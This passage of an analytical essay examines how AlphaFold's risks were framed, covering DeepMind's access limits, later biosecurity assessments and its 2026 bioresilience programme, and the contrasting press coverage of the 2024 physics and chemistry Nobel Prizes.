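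DeepMind had also given a commercial reason for limiting access. Kohli told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". That July, Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in Wisconsin who had endorsed the letter, compared the two statements in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*. DeepMind had never explicitly said that it was limiting access because of biosecurity, wrote Johnson (2024). By contrast, when it released AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, in 2023, it shared the code but withheld some parts of the model, and explained that it wanted to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson thought this a good compromise, because other scientists could check the method but a malicious person could not quickly copy the result.

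Johnson had found only one passing remark about risk, in a press release, and seems to have missed the biosecurity paper, which would have strengthened his argument. DeepMind's authors had concluded that they could safely release the model, and they did not offer misuse as a reason for keeping the code back. After the letter had gathered 500 signatures, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It would hardly have done so that quickly if closure had been an important safeguard, though the server, with its blocked sequences, may have been part of what made the release safe.

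A pledge that protein designers had made two months earlier also supported the critics' case. In March 2024 more than 100 scientists had promised to do their research openly and to restrict access to an AI system only if it had "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". By DeepMind's own account, AlphaFold 3 had no such risks.

Kahn's article shows how easily readers could mistake a commercial restriction for a safety measure. Directly after Jumper's remarks about bioweapons, under the same heading, Kahn reported that outsiders could use the model only through the internet and could not see the code. He did not say that bioweapons were the reason for these limits, but many readers would have assumed so.

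DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a message to users of a molecular-graphics program, Goddard (2024) wrote that researchers who also wanted the trained model had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available* adds that applicants needed an academic affiliation and that the company could refuse them. The licence allowed only non-commercial use. These are conditions a company would set to protect a product, although screening applicants could also stop some people with bad intentions.

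Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose team had already begun to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the published outline, complained that Nature expected academics but not companies to share their code. The argument continued in 2026, when Isomorphic Labs announced a more powerful drug-discovery model and kept it entirely private. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported that scientists working on open alternatives could only guess how it worked.

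Hassabis said in 2022 that AI researchers might have to stop open-sourcing everything because of people with bad intentions. His companies have since become less open, but they have given business reasons. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company has closed a model for profit or for safety, and the company has no strong incentive to say which.

### Whether the low-risk judgement has held

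In 2024, DeepMind's researchers considered AlphaFold 3 safe, thought that design tools needed watching, and were fairly relaxed about language models. Evidence since then has supported the first of these judgements most.

#### Structure prediction

To make a case against AlphaFold itself, someone would have to show that a lack of accurate structures is what stops malicious people from making weapons. None of the later assessments described here makes that argument. They raise concerns about tools that propose new sequences and assistants that can explain and operate such tools. DeepMind had judged its own product, but it did more than most developers. The Biosecurity Statements Repository credits it with a public statement on dual use, expert advice, evaluations and consultations.

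#### Biological design tools

Protein designers were the first to organise. In October 2023 Baker's Institute for Protein Design in Seattle held a meeting on AI safety in protein science, which led to the commitments of March 2024. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* quotes Baker, who wanted scientists to minimise "the chance that our tools could ever be misused to cause harm". About a week later the commitments had 154 signatories from 28 countries, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). The total later passed 170.

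The signatories thought that the benefits of AI protein design outweighed the risks. They promised to review new models for safety before releasing them, to report worrying research by others, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The Decoder reported that they considered DNA suppliers important because a protein designed on a computer can do no harm until someone makes it, which normally requires synthetic DNA. GeekWire compared the process to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. The promises were voluntary, and participants at a follow-up workshop in January 2025 were still working out recommended actions.

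While AlphaFold's makers were emphasizing its medical benefits, David Baker, who would later share the Nobel Prize with them, had signed a public statement that his own field, protein design, could be abused. He also spoke of the benefits, mentioning vaccines and new materials in the same quotation. It seems a scientist can present work as both a benefit and a risk without much damage to its reputation.

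The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025 at the request of the Department of Defense. One of the study's two chairs, Lynda Stuart, had been executive director of Baker's institute, so the committee understood the tools well and had a leader from the field it was judging. The study's summary moves directly from the chemistry Nobel to the concern that people could misuse tools built for good purposes. The press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), mentions both the benefits and the need to protect against misuse in its headline.

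The committee's findings were fairly calm. A summary figure in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* describes current biological models as limited in their ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a University of Virginia blog post, the committee opposed blanket restrictions based on hypothetical dangers and preferred to decide in advance what to do if the tools acquire particular abilities. One committee member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people made out.

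Later figures look more alarming. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Analysts studied 57 of the most advanced more closely, and 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the think tank BISI on the report of that name, gives the same percentage and adds that 23 per cent of the top tools had high potential for misuse.

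The percentages describe only a few tools, since 23 per cent of 57 is 13 and 61.5 per cent of 13 is eight. Eight openly available programs could still be too many, and nobody can withdraw them because their code is public. The wider finding in BISI's commentary, that only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards, is probably more telling. AlphaFold 3's server, which blocked a few viruses, belonged to that minority.

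The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that a sequence proposed by a model has no use until someone makes and tests it, so misuse would still require laboratory work. Pannu and colleagues listed worrying abilities that biological AI might acquire and found that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one.

#### Language models

DeepMind's 2024 paper is now out of date on language models. It cited a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of the day. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an international scientific review, AI systems matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Major developers had released some models with extra safeguards because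 they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. The report still found "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises the overall risk.

In 2024 DeepMind researchers reassured readers that people need scientific expertise to use narrow biological models effectively. AI agents, language models that can carry out tasks with other software, are weakening that barrier. The 2026 report describes agents that operate biological tools and laboratory equipment for a user who gives instructions in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body that DeepMind has supported, reports that agents can already choose and run several such tools at a basic level. The brief raises the concern that this may reduce the expertise a user needs.

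If that continues, a judgement about AlphaFold made in 2021 or 2024 could become outdated even though AlphaFold has not changed. A structure predictor would presumably be among the least worrying tools for an agent to run, but the claim that only experts can use such programs is less reassuring than it was.

### The bioresilience programme

On 16 July 2026 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced a joint programme to help society withstand natural or deliberate outbreaks. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) lists the misuse of AI among the threats in its opening lines. The company's announcements of AlphaFold in 2020 and 2021 did not mention misuse.

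The programme has three parts. To prevent misuse, the company tests models such as Gemini for dangerous abilities and monitors how people use them. It is also trying to adapt its method of watermarking AI output to biology, which could help DNA suppliers spot risky AI-written sequences. To detect outbreaks, it is using AI to make genetic samples cheaper to analyse. To respond to them, it is giving trusted researchers access to its latest systems for designing vaccines, and Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit to design treatments in an emergency, including one caused by the misuse of advanced AI. The companies had formed more than 15 partnerships in the preceding year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups.

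The safeguards in the announcement are for Gemini. The company lists AlphaFold among the breakthroughs that are "radically shifting the balance" in favour of defence, and treats it as evidence that AI can protect people. This is reasonable given what AlphaFold does, but it also means that the story of AlphaFold's benefits now supports a case for building more powerful systems, some of which the company says it must guard against.

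Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of ability without suitable protections. Its evaluations showed that no model had reached that level. The company was again judging its own models, but this time a reporter had asked about it on the day of the announcement. DeepMind was also offering its newest biological systems only to partners it had chosen in 2026, whereas anyone could download AlphaFold's predictions and code in 2021.

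## The 2024 Nobel Prizes to Hinton and to AlphaFold's makers

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto for their work on neural networks. The next day it gave the chemistry prize to David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper. Because the same institution awarded both prizes and many of the same news organisations covered them, the week allows a rough comparison between the reception of AlphaFold and that of another achievement in AI. Hinton's prize produced headlines about the danger of AI, and AlphaFold's mostly did not.

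### What the Academy wrote

The Academy awarded the physics prize to Hopfield and Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", and the chemistry prize to Baker "for computational protein design" and to Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction". Neither citation mentions danger, and the chemistry citation does not mention AI.

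The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' two press releases are just as cheerful. *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) ends with the claim that predicting and designing proteins "confers the greatest benefit to humankind". In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, says that the laureates' work "has already been of the greatest benefit". Both phrases echo Alfred Nobel, who founded the prizes for those who had conferred the greatest benefit on humankind. The Academy would have praised any winning work in these terms, so its silence about danger in a press release reveals little about how it saw AlphaFold.

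The Academy paid more attention to the ethics of AI when explaining the physics prize than when explaining the chemistry prize. At the physics press conference, Moons said that machine learning had enormous benefits but that "its rapid development has also raised concerns about our future", and that people shared a responsibility to use it safely and ethically. Her committee wrote, in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), that humanity now had a new tool "which we can choose to use for good purposes". The Academy's guide to the physics prize for general readers, *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), has one sentence on the wide discussion of ethical issues around the technology. The equivalent guide to the chemistry prize has no such sentence and ends with hopes for protein design, including vaccines, targeted drugs and a greener chemical industry.

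This omission is odder for Baker's half of the prize than for AlphaFold's, because seven months earlier Baker and other protein designers had publicly promised to guard against misuse of their tools. Johan Åqvist of the chemistry committee told reporters that "you can almost construct any type of protein now". He meant this as praise, but a biosecurity specialist might have found it worrying.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences saw the two prizes as connected. In its physics guide, it gave protein structure prediction as a recent use of machine learning. In its chemistry guide, it explained that AlphaFold uses transformers, the type of neural network behind what the Academy called "the recent enormous breakthrough in AI". So the Academy presented AlphaFold as a product of the technology that Moons had expressed concern about, but did not mention that concern in its chemistry announcement.

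### How reporters told the two stories

Scientific American offers the clearest comparison because it reported both prizes as they were announced. *Nobel Prize in Physics Awarded for Breakthroughs in Machine Learning* (2024) introduces Hinton in its second paragraph as a leading advocate of better safeguards and quotes his fear of "these things getting out of control". Lee Billings ends the article with Moons's remarks, which he describes as covering both promise and peril.

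Scientific American's *2024 Chemistry Nobel Awarded for Cracking the Secret Code of Proteins* (2024) appeared a day later. It covers medicine and a possible nasal spray against COVID-19. It also describes how Amanda Morris, a chemist at Virginia Tech, hopes to get renewable energy from artificial versions of the proteins plants use in photosynthesis. The writer noted that forms of AI had now won two Nobels in two days and quoted Morris on how AI would speed up discovery, but did not repeat the concern that had framed the physics story. The writer had also once moderated a panel on protein design where Baker spoke, and so came to the story from the protein side.

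Other outlets also stressed danger when covering the physics prize and achievement when covering the chemistry prize. Free Malaysia Today's *Scientists sound AI alarm after winning physics Nobel* (2024) put the danger in its headline and reported that Hopfield was worried too. He called recent advances "very unnerving" and reasoned from physics that when many parts interact, the whole can behave in ways nobody would predict from the parts, so "some spontaneous but unwanted thing" may be hidden in the system. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *Trio wins chemistry Nobel for protein design, prediction* (2024) opened with the jury's praise for work of "enormous potential". In The New York Times' *Nobel Prize in Chemistry Goes to 3 Scientists*, the summary under the headline noted that this was the week's second Nobel to involve AI, and the first sentence presented the discoveries as evidence of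 what advanced technology could do.

The Associated Press (AP) story on the chemistry prize, carried by Newsday (2024), opened with new drugs and materials, and explained the importance of the work through vaccines, smarter medicines and enzymes that could break down plastic. Near the end, in a passage on the role of AI, it reported that Hinton had told a news conference he expected great benefits in health care but worried about machines more intelligent than people, because "no one really knows whether we're going to be able to control them". AP's readers therefore met a warning about AI in a story about AlphaFold, but it came from a physics laureate and concerned a different kind of system.

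The AP reporter had probably heard a warning from Hassabis as well. The AP story quotes an online briefing at which Hassabis described his "normal morning" and the Academy's attempts to reach him through his wife. The same phrase and anecdote appear in a British agency story, the Jersey Evening Post's *AI in wrong hands could be ‘used for harm’, warns Sir Demis*, which opens with his remarks about harm. If both reporters heard the same briefing, the AP reporter left out the warning that the British reporter led with.

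The Jersey Evening Post had covered the physics prize in the same way. Its *Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI's growing danger after Nobel Prize win* (2024) begins with the warning and then describes his work and life. The newspaper treated the two men almost identically, so winning a prize for proteins did not rule out a story about danger.

Axios covered both prizes in one article. In explaining why they mattered, it mentioned the concern that AI might put advanced science "in the hands of bad actors". This worry about misuse is closer to biology than Hinton's worry about control, but Axios gave it only one sentence and did not connect it with any particular tool.

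#### Two men with "completely divergent views"

The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily drew the sharpest contrast between Hinton and Hassabis. Its article *Nobel Physics Winner Hilton and Chemistry Laureate Herschabis... AI Field Superstars*, whose English version misspells both names, described them as former colleagues with "completely divergent views". It represented Hinton with a line about uncontrollable AI smarter than humans, and Hassabis with one about AI accelerating discovery. The article has other mistakes, such as saying that Hinton's doctorate was from San Diego, when it was from Edinburgh.

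The article also draws too strong a contrast between Hinton and Hassabis. It quotes Hassabis from the written statement he released after the award, but he had said more at the briefing. It reports that Hinton conceded AI could help health care, so the two men agreed on the benefits, and that week both talked to reporters about misuse and about future systems at least as intelligent as people. They differed over how urgent the danger was and over private companies. The newspaper reports that Hinton said at his press conference that he was proud one of his students had fired Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The student was Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in Altman's brief removal in 2023.

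#### Whether AI belonged in the Nobels

Much of the argument that week was about which science deserved the credit. In Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*, the astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard says he struggles to see Hinton and Hopfield's work as a discovery in physics and guesses that the Nobel "got hit by AI hype". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder regretted that her field had lost its yearly moment of public attention. Others replied that the early networks borrowed their mathematics from physics, including the idea of a system settling into its state of lowest energy.

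These complaints were mostly about the physics prize, and AlphaFold's critics were milder. David Jones, a bioinformatician at University College London who had worked with DeepMind on AlphaFold 1, said that the system did not radically change the underlying science and succeeded because DeepMind had combined existing ideas so well. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made nearly the same observation in 2021 and found it alarming, because only one company knew how to do it. Jones was sharing credit among biologists. Jumper did the same at DeepMind's press briefing, where he said that the team had not simply "pressed the AI button" and gone home, and that each structure in the public archive represented years of somebody's work.

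Philip Ball, the science writer who in 2020 had disputed that AlphaFold solved protein folding, reported a deeper complaint in The New World's *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?* (2024). Some chemists objected that AlphaFold does not think like a chemist and succeeds by using a great deal of computing power. Ball connected this with a general anxiety that machines will compose music or make films the same way. AlphaFold helped provoke this worry about AI, which concerned what would be left for people to do rather than weapons or loss of control.

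### What Hassabis said about harm

At his briefing on 9 October, Hassabis called AI a "very powerful" and "dual-purpose" technology. He said it could become one of the most beneficial technologies ever, but that "bad actors" could also use it for harm. He said that as systems became more powerful, people would have to think hard about how to encourage the good uses while limiting the bad ones. In his view, today's AI systems were not dangerous, though this might change as they advanced and reached "human level" intelligence.

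He was talking about AI in general, but AlphaFold was one of the systems that existed then, so his remarks included it among those he considered safe. The Jersey Evening Post does not report him mentioning proteins, viruses or biological weapons in connection with harm. He said people would look back on AlphaFold as the first proof point of AI's potential to accelerate science, a phrase he had been using since 2022.

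Hassabis drew only a hopeful lesson from AlphaFold. He did not present its early success as a sign that dangerous systems might also arrive early, although he said the danger would come with human-level AI, which his company was trying to build.

Google DeepMind's own announcement, *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024), does not mention the warning. It contains written statements by both men about discovery, disease and therapies, and lists five earlier awards for AlphaFold, including the Lasker award for basic medical research and the Keio Medical Science Prize. Medical award bodies had been honouring AlphaFold for more than a year before the Academy did. A reporter who relied on this page, as the Korean newspaper may have done, would have found no sign that Hassabis saw any risk in AI.

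#### "It just sort of analyses data"

Hassabis made the remark that did most that day to make AI sound harmless, though he was talking about AI's role in prizes rather than its dangers. At a press conference, according to Axios, he said it was "far too premature to talk about AI being involved in all prizes". He said that people ask the questions and develop the hypotheses, and that AI systems cannot do any of that: "It just sort of analyses data right now."

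Hassabis was discussing whether machines would take over science, and he meant his answer to credit human scientists. He said much the same to Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize website, who telephoned him soon after the Academy did. In Smith's *Interview* (2024), he calls these systems tools that are good at finding patterns in data but cannot work out the right question or hypothesis. He limited both statements in time, saying "right now" in one and "the next foreseeable future" in the other.

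The remark described AlphaFold accurately but simplified AI as it stood in October 2024, when millions of people were using chatbots that wrote essays and computer code. It also did not explain how bad actors could misuse AI, which he had warned about, and the warning by itself did not convey that he considered current systems safe. Each news story had room for only one or two such sentences, so readers of different outlets got quite different impressions of him.

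#### December in Stockholm

Hassabis said more about rules when the laureates gathered in Stockholm to collect their prizes. At a news conference there on 7 December, he and Hinton both said that AI needed strong regulation, Dawn (2024) reported. Hassabis called AI "a very important technology to regulate" but said the hard part was getting the rules right when it was moving so fast. He recommended "fast and nimble" regulations, and said governments should start from their existing rules in areas such as health care and transport, watch how the technology developed and adapt quickly. He thought the underlying issue was what people wanted to use AI for and how to make sure that all of humanity benefited.

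Hinton said he wished he had thought about safety earlier. He complained that governments were unwilling to regulate themselves over weapons that choose their own targets, and that the main arms-supplying countries were racing to build them. The two laureates agreed that regulation was needed but worried about different failures. Hassabis feared clumsy or outdated rules, a reasonable concern, though also what one might expect from the head of a company that would have to obey them. Hinton feared that governments would exempt the most dangerous uses.

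Again, Hassabis said nothing about AlphaFold, which came up in the report only as the reason for his prize. The day before, he had recorded a longer conversation for the Nobel website. One of the interviewer's 26 questions was about his biggest concerns around AI, and the question and answer together took about a minute.

### What the comparison can show

The two prizes differed in too many ways for anyone to say which difference produced the contrast in coverage. Reporters already knew Hinton as the "Godfather of AI" who had left Google to warn about its dangers, whereas Hassabis was running Google DeepMind. Hinton had helped invent a general method that underlies chatbots, face recognition and much else, while Hassabis won for a program that does one task in biology. The chemistry prize also came second, on Wednesday, when reporters had already written about the danger of AI and some may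 have wanted a different story.

Hopfield, who shared the physics prize with Hinton, had not made headlines by leaving a technology company, but reporters quoted his warning beside Hinton's. This suggests that Hinton's personal history was not the only reason coverage of the physics prize focused on danger. The evidence is weak, because people may have asked Hopfield about danger only after hearing from Hinton.

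Baker worked at a university, his field was more open to misuse than structure prediction, and he had said publicly that his tools might one day cause harm. Yet AP and Scientific American quoted or described him on medicines, nasal sprays and pollution, which suggests that neither independence from a large company nor a record of concern was enough to bring danger into the coverage. Perhaps nobody asked him about misuse, or perhaps he preferred to enjoy the day. Either way, reporters seem to have focused on medicine when the subject was proteins, whoever was speaking. The British agency story shows that they could still cover the danger if a famous laureate raised it himself and a reporter thought it the best angle.

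Reporters had good reason to treat the two prizes differently, because neural networks lead to systems that might escape control and AlphaFold does not. But the work that won the physics prize was harmless. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the network in Hopfield's 1982 paper had 30 nodes and fewer than 500 adjustable values, while today's largest language models can have more than a trillion. A network of 30 nodes can restore a smudged picture and do very little else, which makes it far less capable than AlphaFold.

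Reporters who wrote about danger in connection with Hopfield and Hinton were judging the work by what other people later built on it, but they judged AlphaFold by what it did itself or by the medicines it might lead to. They had some reason for the difference. By 2024 chatbots were widely known, whereas the design tools that borrowed from AlphaFold were known mainly to specialists, and nobody had shown that those tools had caused harm. Still, a reporter who treated the two prizes the same way would have asked Baker and Hassabis what tools built on AlphaFold might do.

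All this rests on a handful of stories, most of them in English and some by news agencies whose reports run in many newspapers. A systematic count might find more or fewer warnings in the chemistry coverage.

### Hinton's new authority

Hinton intended to use the prize to draw attention to his warnings about AI. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*, written before he left for Stockholm.

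*Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton Awarded Nobel Prizes* (2024) also predicted that the award would strengthen the reputation that already amplified Hinton's statements about AI risk. An unsigned copy of the post appears on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors forums where people worried about that risk gather. The post described AlphaFold's contributions to biology as "relatively undisputed" and did not discuss whether they had any bearing on risk. Even for this audience, it treated only Hinton's prize as important for safety. In a footnote, the writer recalled being disappointed by the lack of depth in Hinton's public claims and unable to tell which policies he supported, but acknowledged that journalists' reporting might have been to blame.

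Unlike this writer, who welcomed the prospect, Ball feared that the Nobel would seem to validate Hinton's "errant comments" on what AI could already do and on the threat it posed to human existence. He noted that the prizes often confer "undeserved guru status". He made the point in a parenthesis and did not explain where Hinton was wrong. His argument about Nobel Prizes is sound, since the Academy had rewarded work on neural networks and not forecasts about them. The prize did not change the evidence for Hinton's warnings.

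In *Banquet speech*, given at the Nobel banquet on 10 December, Hinton (2024) said that the physics and chemistry committees had both recognised progress in "a new form of Artificial Intelligence", and that it would raise productivity in almost every industry. He then listed risks that governments urgently needed to address, including surveillance, online fraud, weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, and the possibility that people would soon use AI to create "terrible new viruses". In the longer term he feared digital beings more intelligent than humans, and he said that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first.

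Hinton described the protein work and the systems he feared as the same kind of AI, which most reporters had not done in October, though he did not name AlphaFold or suggest that it could make viruses. His remark about companies also conflicted with what Hassabis had told the Nobel website on the day of the chemistry prize. Asked whether it mattered that a private company had done the work, Hassabis said he did not think so, because such research needs a lot of expensive computing and private money can pay for it.

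Ball raised his worry about gurus only about Hinton, but it applies to Hassabis too. The chemistry prize made Hassabis one of the most respected scientists in the world, and it lent weight to his assurance that current AI was not dangerous, just as the physics prize lent weight to Hinton's warnings. The Academy had not judged Hassabis's claim either, and he ran a company that sold AI.

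## Which explanations fit the record

Warnings about AlphaFold were rare in all four episodes. This needs a special explanation only if newspapers often warned about other kinds of AI at the time.

### Public concern about AI

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults every year since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The percentages below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

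| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

DeepMind opened the protein database four months before the first of these surveys and expanded it to 200 million structures between the first and the second. Concern rose by one percentage point in that time, which could easily be chance, or an effect of the new wording Pew adopted after 2021. It then rose by 14 points in less than eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which made language models famous, on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the second survey.

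The polls cannot show whether the 2020 result worried anyone, because Pew first asked the question a year later. The question is also about daily life, where few people other than biologists come across protein structures, so someone who found AlphaFold alarming could reasonably have ignored it when answering. Americans seem to think of things that affect them more directly. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021, and 71 per cent now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

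### How often newspapers warned about AI

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles with AI as the central topic, published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. The period begins three weeks before DeepMind opened its database and ends four weeks before DeepMind expanded it. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 points, including whether benefits or costs were more prominent.

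Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 per cent of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37 per cent. Over half of the articles mentioned the shortcomings of AI systems, and about a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only about 10 per cent mentioned that AI might contribute to crime, war or insecurity, 9 per cent mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk, and just a few mentioned a threat to human existence. Journalists almost never used the term "artificial general intelligence", and those who did were usually criticising it as hype.

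So an article about AI in a leading American newspaper in 2021 usually left out weapons and loss of control, whatever kind of AI it was about. If stories about AlphaFold had mentioned crime, war or security at the same 10 per cent rate, the chance that 12 independent stories would all omit the subject would be 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. It would take 29 stories without a mention to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and more in practice, because reporters who work from the same press release are not independent. The stories about the 2020 result described in earlier sections are too few to show that reporters treated AlphaFold more gently than other AI.

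Vicsek and colleagues also found that journalists expressed disappointment with AI more often than they hyped it. A 2021 New York Times article presented Watson, which IBM had once promoted as an adviser to doctors, as an example of hype and hubris. Other writers told readers to expect small steps, not a revolution. The most plausible reason to see AlphaFold as a warning was that it suggested AI was advancing faster than expected, and these newspapers told readers roughly the opposite. Anyone who believed them would probably have seen AlphaFold as an exception.

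João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied a longer period, from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the contest, the database and the first ten months of ChatGPT. They compared The New York Times with De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of the study, all three newspapers repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and journalists commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

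These nuclear comparisons seem to contradict the calm that Vicsek and colleagues found, and one newspaper is in both studies. The most likely explanation is that most of the comparisons date from 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, and journalists associated AI more closely with danger.

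Even after ChatGPT, extinction was not the main worry in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract the harms mentioned in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model identified at least one negative impact in 16,312 articles, or 38 per cent. Of the six groups of harms, existential risks ranked fifth, behind harms to society, legal rights, the safety of online content and people's thinking, and ahead of only environmental risks.

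News coverage of AI before ChatGPT was therefore generally mildly positive and mostly about the present. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, cites a review of 30 earlier studies that reached a similar conclusion, finding "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them.

All these researchers counted AI news as a whole, and none set out to measure coverage of AlphaFold. Doing so would mean comparing every AlphaFold story in a news archive with stories about other AI results from the same newspapers and months. Without that comparison, the general figures suggest only that much of the silence about AlphaFold was part of a wider silence about AI.

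### Benefits that make risks look smaller

Some psychological research suggests that a cheerful story could have made AlphaFold look safer. People often judge a technology by whether they feel good or bad about it, a habit that Paul Slovic and his colleagues called the affect heuristic. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it tend to do the reverse. In reality, risk and benefit often go together, since people rarely accept a dangerous technology that doesn't benefit them.

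Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, people rated the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities. Those given very little time showed a stronger tendency to rate useful things as safe and risky things as useless, which makes sense if they were relying on a general feeling. In another experiment, participants read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Reading that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimates of the risk, although the text had given them no information about risk.

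The coverage of AlphaFold in 2020 was much like the text about high benefits that Finucane's participants read about nuclear power. If readers responded the same way, they would have concluded that AlphaFold's risk was low without thinking about what the risk might be.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a more recent survey, gives this some support. In it, 1,100 people in Germany each rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as raising living standards or seeing humans as a threat. They rated each statement for risk, benefit and overall value. The average ratings for risk and benefit together explained 96 per cent of the differences in overall value between statements, though the figure is this high partly because averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Benefit had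 the larger standardised weight, 0.71 against −0.50 for risk, so a statement one standard deviation higher in perceived benefit scored 0.71 standard deviations higher in overall value if its perceived risk was the same. The survey cannot show whether people felt positive because they saw a benefit or saw a benefit because they already felt positive.

The affect heuristic explains readers' reactions better than those of reporters or specialists. The LessWrong commenters of 2020 already expected that advances in AI could be dangerous, yet most of them wrote about proteins. A connection with medicine also doesn't always make AI look safe. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people saw AI in health care as more beneficial than AI in other fields, but also a study in which medical uses seemed particularly risky.

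Finucane and her colleagues showed that people can judge a risk to be low without having learned anything about it, but that judgment can still be correct. Readers may have relied on a feeling to reach the same conclusion about AlphaFold that DeepMind's experts reached through discussion.

### The narrow domain

AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes and cannot escape anyone's control, which explains well why reporters did not raise that danger. Its narrowness explains much less about why they did not raise misuse, because a narrow program can be dangerous if the one thing it does well is useful to someone making a weapon. The software that listed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022 only proposed molecules and estimated their properties, yet people took the result as a warning.

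Narrowness also did not determine how people saw AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Brauner and colleagues cite a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The Chinese articles more often portrayed AlphaGo as unthreatening. The program was the same in both countries, so the difference must have come from the journalists, their sources or their readers. The sample is small, and AlphaGo's public defeat of a famous person was a more personal event than AlphaFold's high score in a contest that most people had never heard of.

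AlphaFold's narrowness partly excuses reporters for not treating it as a warning about the speed of AI progress, since they could sensibly have thought that success with proteins revealed little about general AI. But they judged the early neural networks behind the physics Nobel by what came after them, while they associated AlphaFold with medicine.

Hassabis's warnings in October 2024 suggest that this association is hard to break, because they were about AI in general and people did not connect them to AlphaFold. The affect heuristic does not easily explain this, because the warnings came from the man who made the system. The simpler explanation is that Hassabis never applied them to proteins, and nothing about a program that outputs coordinates led anyone else to do so.

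### The people who told the story

Vicsek and colleagues sorted the articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers who were developing the system as having a stake, because such researchers can depend on its success for money and reputation and may care about it personally.

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
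|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is large, but the choice of sources may not have caused it. Reporters covering a product launch call the company, while those writing about face recognition and wrongful arrests call lawyers and campaigners. In both cases, the reporters had probably settled on the angle before they called anyone.

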